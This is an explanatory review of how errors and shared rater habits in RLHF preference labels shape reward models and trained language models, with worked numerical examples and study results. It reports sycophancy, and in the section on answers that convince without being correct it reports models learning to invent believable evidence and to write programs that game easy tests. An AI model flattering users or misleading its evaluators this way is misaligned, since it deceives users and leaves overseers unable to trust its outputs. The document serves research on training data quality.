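The simplest repair is to drop labels that are probably wrong. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs with a large gap between their reward model's scores. This consistently helped when errors were more common on close pairs, even though an 80% confidence threshold removed more than half the data. It did not help when errors were completely random, because clear pairs were just as likely to be mislabeled. Raising the threshold to 99% left too little data and made the results worse. The test favored the filter, which used the same scores that defined the correct labels. They also tried two common ways to prevent overfitting, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), but these generally did not help.

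A filter can catch random errors if it compares each label with what similar examples suggest. Pan and colleagues built one that leaves out the most inconsistent labels, and tested it on three datasets after reversing 20% of the labels. They measured R², the share of the variation in clean labels that the reward model could predict:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
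| Ordinary training | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Basic corrected loss | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Best corrected loss, with rates that vary by item | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Their filter | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The effect on trained language models was smaller. When the filtered reward model guided a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its safety scores on three benchmarks rose from 0.73 to 0.75, 0.22 to 0.27, and 0.66 to 0.68. The researchers did not report scores for a model trained on clean labels, so it is unclear how much of the harm from label errors the filter undid.

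Filtering can also remove the labels that a reward model most needs. Suppose annotators are right on 80% of 1,000 pairs. An existing reward model is right on 90% of the 800 easy pairs but only 40% of the 200 hard ones, perhaps because the better answer is short and the model favors long ones. The laboratory drops every label that the model disagrees with:

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
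|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 800, of which 80% correct | 200, of which 80% correct | 1,000, of which 80% correct |
| After filtering | 592, of which 97% correct | 88, of which 73% correct | 680, of which 94% correct |

Overall accuracy looks much better, but the filter has removed 96 of the 160 correct labels on hard pairs, and the remaining labels on those pairs are less accurate than before. A new reward model trained on the filtered labels would be more likely to repeat the old one's mistakes. Giving doubtful pairs less weight instead of removing them, as Huang and colleagues do with contested pairs, keeps some of the evidence from the correct labels. A laboratory would need a separately checked test set with plenty of hard pairs to notice the problem.

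### Relabeling

Dropping a mislabeled pair also wastes data that would be useful with the right label. Cho and colleagues try to recover such pairs during training. Their method trains with ordinary DPO for a while, then compares each label with the model's current preference. If the two match, training reinforces the label. If the model strongly prefers the other response, training pushes toward that response instead. If the model has no clear preference, training treats the pair as close to a tie. In practice, each pair gets a mixture of the three treatments.

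Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%. The method still lost to ordinary DPO in a few cases. RE-PO, the reliability method that had improved Cao and colleagues' models, lost to ordinary DPO on six of seven benchmarks when Cho and colleagues used it with their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A laboratory should therefore test such a method on its own data before relying on it.

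The model may relabel its own mistakes as correct. Cho and colleagues checked for this and report that the method remained stable. But in the example with 1,000 pairs, reversing all 320 labels that the old reward model disagreed with would make every label match that model's prediction. Accuracy would still be 80% overall, but on hard pairs it would fall from 80% to 40%.

Skywork's Liu and colleagues reduced this risk in the fully automated stage by having a group of language models judge a pair again when their reward model disagreed with its existing label. The team also reversed labels in the 14 million pairs it had discarded and added pairs from this pool to the 26 million it had kept. This raised the reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

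Some of that gain may come from the extra data, but in an earlier test, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the team's first reward model. Many of these pairs had machine-made labels, so the gain might be different for labels from a vendor's annotators.

When the labels come from people, a laboratory can send the disputed pairs to new annotators who cannot see the old label or the model's score. This could correct many of the wrong labels without discarding the rest. In the example, half of the 320 disputed labels are wrong, including 69% of those on easy pairs but only 14% of those on hard pairs.

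## How shared rater habits become model behavior

Sending disputed pairs to new annotators works only if the new annotators don't share the old ones' habits. Suppose 10% of annotators always choose the longer of two equally good answers, and the other 90% split evenly. The longer answer then wins

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.50 = 55\%$$

of the labels, and the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, in favor of length. With 100 labels, the measured share would usually fall between 45% and 65%, so chance could hide the habit. With 10,000 labels, it would fall between 54% and 56%. Buying more labels only makes the laboratory more certain of the wrong number.

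Unlike random flips at a rate below 50%, a shared habit can make the worse answer win a direct comparison. If the shorter answer is slightly better, but 10% of annotators always choose the longer one and 55% of the rest prefer the shorter one, the longer answer still gets 10% + 90% × 45% = 50.5% of the labels.

### How training enlarges a small preference

A gap of 0.20 looks harmless next to the gap of 1.39 for an 80–20 preference, but training can turn it into a large change in behavior. In the usual mathematical description of RLHF, the trained model produces answer *y* with probability

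$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π₀ is the starting model, *r* is the reward, and β measures how hard training pursues reward instead of staying close to the starting model. If the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, and they differ only by the gap of 0.20, the result depends on β:

| β | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
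| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version. They assume unlimited preference data, so the bias in their model cannot come from having too few labels. Under light training, a behavior becomes more common if the reward model gives answers that show it a higher average score than answers that don't. Under heavy training, a few very high-scoring answers can matter more than the average.

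How often annotators choose a behavior may not show whether training will encourage it. Suppose users state false beliefs, and on nine out of ten answer pairs, annotators prefer the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time. On the tenth pair, where agreeing would be dangerous, they prefer it only 1% of the time. Annotators then favor agreement in 54% of all judgments. But the average log-odds of preferring agreement, which determine the reward gap, are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so light training would slightly discourage agreement.

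### Length

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowd workers gave longer answers higher scores until the answers became repetitive. This could be a sensible preference for detail. An earlier study, summarized in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), gives clearer evidence of harm. In that study, a model trained on user votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, learned to write long, lower-quality answers.

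Zhang and colleagues thought length was a factor in about 40% of the strongly disputed pairs they read, which suggests that some annotators like long answers and others dislike them. Opposing preferences cancel across the training data, so the reward model learns only the preference that remains.

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth). A program can count words, and a laboratory can subtract a penalty for length from the reward. In the example, a penalty of 0.20 on the longer answer would exactly cancel the effect of the habit. But it would also penalize an answer that is longer because it is more complete. To set the penalty fairly, the laboratory needs pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other.

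### Confident tone

A second experiment by Hosking and colleagues tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer in a cautious, assertive, simple or complex style, or no such instruction. Crowd workers on Prolific then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. After they removed refusals, the shares marked as containing a factual error were:

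| Style | Marked by crowd workers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of these three groups, the assertive answers had the fewest errors according to the crowd workers and the most according to the researchers. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance.

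Lack of time may have contributed. Workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

It is less certain that this habit changed the models. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, but good answers may simply sound more confident. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a Cohere model at the same rated quality. However, the two models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

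### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic researchers and collaborators looked for the habit in the company's preference data. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the annotator's choice from these features. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

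Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred, though not always the best, and annotators also favored truthful answers. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. A 56% preference gives a reward gap of 0.24, slightly more than in the length example.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and tested the reward model used for Claude 2. The model scored a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. This was a harsh test, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction contained no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the agreeing answer usually scored lower, but it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.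 Crowd workers who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

The most recent check is Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, from Meta. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is good behavior, so they graded both how strongly each answer agreed and whether the user's claim was valid. In three datasets, the annotator's preferred answer compared with the rejected one as follows:

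| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer when they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak because the more agreeable answer won only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one in the three datasets. But many pairs were tied on agreement, and a reward model can learn little about agreement from those. When the answers differed in agreement, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in the first two datasets, which is a log-odds of about 0.36. This is a raw association, and the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways.

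The breakdown by type of claim is stronger evidence against a general preference for flattery. Annotators often favored agreement when the user was right. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin for the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A model trained on mostly valid claims could still learn that agreement is rewarded in general. The study didn't train models on these labels, so it can't show whether that happens.

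Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor answers that agree with a user's false belief. For each question containing such a belief, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When they used the same reward models to choose the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

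### Favored words

Annotators can also pass on preferences they don't know they have. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, from before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Both versions continued the same 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the text from the version before this training and 51.4 times in the text from the version after it. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

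The largest percentage increases are unreliable because they start from very low rates. Many words on the list have the same starting rate of 0.6, which probably represents a single occurrence, and the top 20 include "theanine" and "flake". Still, of the 814 words that the second version used significantly more, 813 were also more common in its text than in the human originals.

To find out whether people like such words, the researchers recruited 400 Prolific participants, mostly in Africa, where AI companies often hire annotators. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length on the same subject, one with many of the favored words and one with few. After excluding 187 people, mainly for failing attention checks, the researchers had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more favored words 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.10.

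The effect would probably be even smaller for typical answers, because the researchers picked the 30 pairs with the largest wording differences from thousands of candidates. Llama also wrote the two abstracts in each pair separately, so they could differ in clarity as well as vocabulary. The researchers excluded texts with "delve" and other notorious AI words, which people had begun to dislike, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about those words.

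The pattern extends beyond English. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) summarizes a follow-up in which Juzek compared GPT-4.1's writing with human text in 34 languages. GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning something like "emphasize" in 24 of them. The model may have learned this preference mainly from English feedback and carried it into other languages, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

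Researchers have also tried to explain whole constructions this way. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) studies the habit of denying one description to emphasize another. It suggests that preference training is probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges that it infers this from the research on words. Its measurements compare people with finished assistants and include no model from before preference training.

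### Answers that convince without being correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models more correct or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could check people's judgments against them.

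The researchers used three training rewards. For the questions, one reward model learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit, and another learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they had noticed that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for that problem.

Afterwards, 35 freelancers judged the answers within three minutes each, and 10 students judged the programs within ten minutes. RLHF barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the output and made more mistakes in judging it:

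| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented more believable evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent as long on these programs as on the old ones and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused most of the problem.

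The three-minute deadlines that some contractors have reported could plausibly contribute to these results, because a rushed annotator has to judge by appearance. At 240 words a minute, reading the passage alone would take about 15 minutes. But the study didn't compare models trained on rushed and unhurried judgments, and its time limits applied only to the people who tested the finished models. The reward from untimed judgments also produced a misleading model, so longer deadlines may not be enough to prevent the problem.

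These models were small, at about seven billion parameters, and current models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but checking is still expensive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that an answer that looks sourced can be told apart from one that is sourced only if somebody checks, and it describes preference pipelines as skipping that step.

### What AI-written labels would pass on

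If annotators copy their labels from a chatbot, the chatbot's habits enter the data. Suppose 30% of labels come from a chatbot that always chooses the longer of two equally good answers, and the rest come from people who choose the longer answer half the time. The longer answer then wins 65% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry reward model fit to these labels would score it about 0.62 higher, which is the log-odds of a 65% win rate.

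Chatbots' preferences also differ from people's in less obvious ways. Buyl and colleagues compared how people and models rank principles that favor different answers. Reward models trained on human preferences could come close to the human ranking, but the rankings of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from it significantly. Training on labels from these models would therefore give a model different priorities from people's.

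Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide direct evidence that an AI rater's standards can change a trained model. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and some of the rubrics encouraged sycophancy anyway. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric discouraged corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, with a language model using the rubrics to score answers during training.

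The researchers picked 20 values likely to cause sycophancy. For each value, they trained one model with a rubric that emphasized it and another with a rubric that favored its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test prompts and the second with 36.9%. This gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points after 10 steps. A neutral rubric gave 37.9%, so emphasizing a value added about two points. With 20 random values, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement for some values and reduced it for others.

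This experiment is about openly using an AI judge, but the reward model receives the same kind of label when an annotator secretly copies a chatbot's verdict. The main difference is that the laboratory chose the judge's rubric and can read it, but doesn't know what the annotator asked the chatbot. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human feedback with rules or models to avoid human biases. That could help with sycophancy, but only if the people writing the rules don't introduce the same bias.

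The evidence on AI-written answers is less direct. Training a model to imitate an answer makes the model more likely to produce that text. If an annotator copied the answer from a chatbot, that includes the chatbot's stock phrases and factual mistakes. Laboratories often train small models on the answers of larger ones, and the small models pick up both skills and style. By analogy, a batch of answers that annotators secretly copied from a chatbot should have the same effect. The size of the effect would depend on how much of the training data comes from that batch and on whether the chatbot is better or worse than the annotators it replaced.

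### Other explanations

These behaviors may also come from sources other than annotators. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so pre-training or imitation of written answers probably contributed. *Artificial Epanorthosis* suggests that the web's plentiful advertising and motivational writing is another source of emphatic constructions.

Pre-training and annotators can both be responsible for a model's behavior, because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviors that the model already shows. Suppose training with a reward that favors agreement multiplies the odds that a model agrees with a false claim by 2.7. A model that agreed with false claims 20% of the time before this training would do so 40% of the time afterward, while one that started at 0.1% would reach only 0.3%.

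Laboratories' own choices can outweigh both. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 9.1 from Claude Opus 4.6 and none from Meta's Llama models. An early version of Llama 3.1 8B used about 0.5, so Meta's later training removed the habit. The paper attributes the differences to RLHF, but its comparison doesn't separate the effects of RLHF from those of the other training that finished assistants go through. According to the paper, OpenAI has also adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes because of user preferences.

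Sycophancy varies just as much. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests of 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Putting a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate by seven points on average, without any further training. A laboratory that saw more sycophancy after adding a memory feature could therefore wrongly blame its annotators.

Feedback from ordinary users may also explain sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, accounts of such incidents blame the excessive weight given to short-term preference signals. If those signals came from ordinary users, as some did for GPT-4o, better checks on a vendor's annotators would not have prevented the problem.

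Chatbot Arena's results are consistent with this explanation. Its voters are members of the public who judge answers to their own prompts, and they favored agreement with invalid moral claims much more than Community Alignment's paid annotators did. But the two groups saw different conversations and had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being a user.

A laboratory can narrow down the cause by testing the model after each stage of training. Juzek and Ward's comparison covers several stages at once, including instruction training and safety work, though they consider human feedback the most plausible cause. A stronger test would be to train the same starting model twice, once with the suspected labels and once with replacement labels from annotators who lack the habit.

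### Finding habits before training

Buying more labels makes a shared habit easier to measure but doesn't remove it. To distinguish a 55% preference from an even split, with a 10% chance of a false positive and a 10% chance of a false negative, a laboratory needs about 650 labels on pairs that differ only in the suspected feature. For the 52.4% preference in the word experiment, it needs about 2,800. An audit of 100 labels would usually miss either preference.

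When the laboratory doesn't know which habit to look for, it can use the method that Sharma and colleagues applied to Anthropic's data. A language model labels the features of each pair of responses, and a regression estimates how much each feature affects the rater's choice when the others stay the same. The model may label some features incorrectly, especially truthfulness. Related features are also hard to separate, and the researchers had to combine the user's stated and implied beliefs because they could not reliably estimate the two effects.

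The metrics by Buyl and colleagues show which principle annotators put first when two conflict. They can reveal, for example, that annotators consistently rank politeness above accuracy even though the written guide puts accuracy first. For sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend separating valid from invalid claims and then changing the mix or weight of examples before training. A laboratory can't tell from an overall agreement rate whether annotators are rewarding flattery or agreement with correct claims.

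A laboratory can also train a trial reward model and give it matched answers, as Shapira and colleagues did. If it prefers agreement with false claims, their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from agreeing answers to those prompts:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y)$$

Here *A* is 1 if the answer agrees with the false claim and 0 otherwise, and λ is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. To use the formula, a person or program has to identify which claims are false and which answers agree with them. If a program does this, the language model may learn to agree in ways that the program misses.

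### What rater guides can change

Lambert writes that the criteria laboratories give annotators often don't cover habits such as sycophancy. Guides like Project Lily's, which tell annotators to look for flattery, are meant to fill that gap. Some evidence suggests that instructions can change what annotators reward. When Hosking and colleagues asked people to check answers for a list of errors before scoring them, the scores reflected those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list.

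The same study shows that asking separate questions does not always produce separate judgments. When researchers paired a good answer with one written for a different prompt, annotators marked the irrelevant answer as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the prompt. Their overall impression of the answer had influenced their judgment of its facts.

A guide also can't help annotators recognize a falsehood they believe themselves. They need sources and time to use them, or expertise. Having different people write the prompts and judge the answers, as in Project Lily, may also help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would reduce sycophancy, but they haven't tested it. Lambert points out that the separation makes long conversations impractical, since someone has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue.

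A badly worded guide can replace one shared habit with another. Annotators told to look out for flattery may start rejecting answers that rightly agree with the user. A laboratory could test for this by giving the guide to a random half of its annotators and having everyone judge the same pairs of answers. Suppose annotators without the guide choose the answer that agrees with the user for 45% of false claims and 90% of true ones. If those with the guide choose it for 30% and 89%, the guide is working. If they choose it for 30% and 70%, they have mostly learned to distrust agreement.
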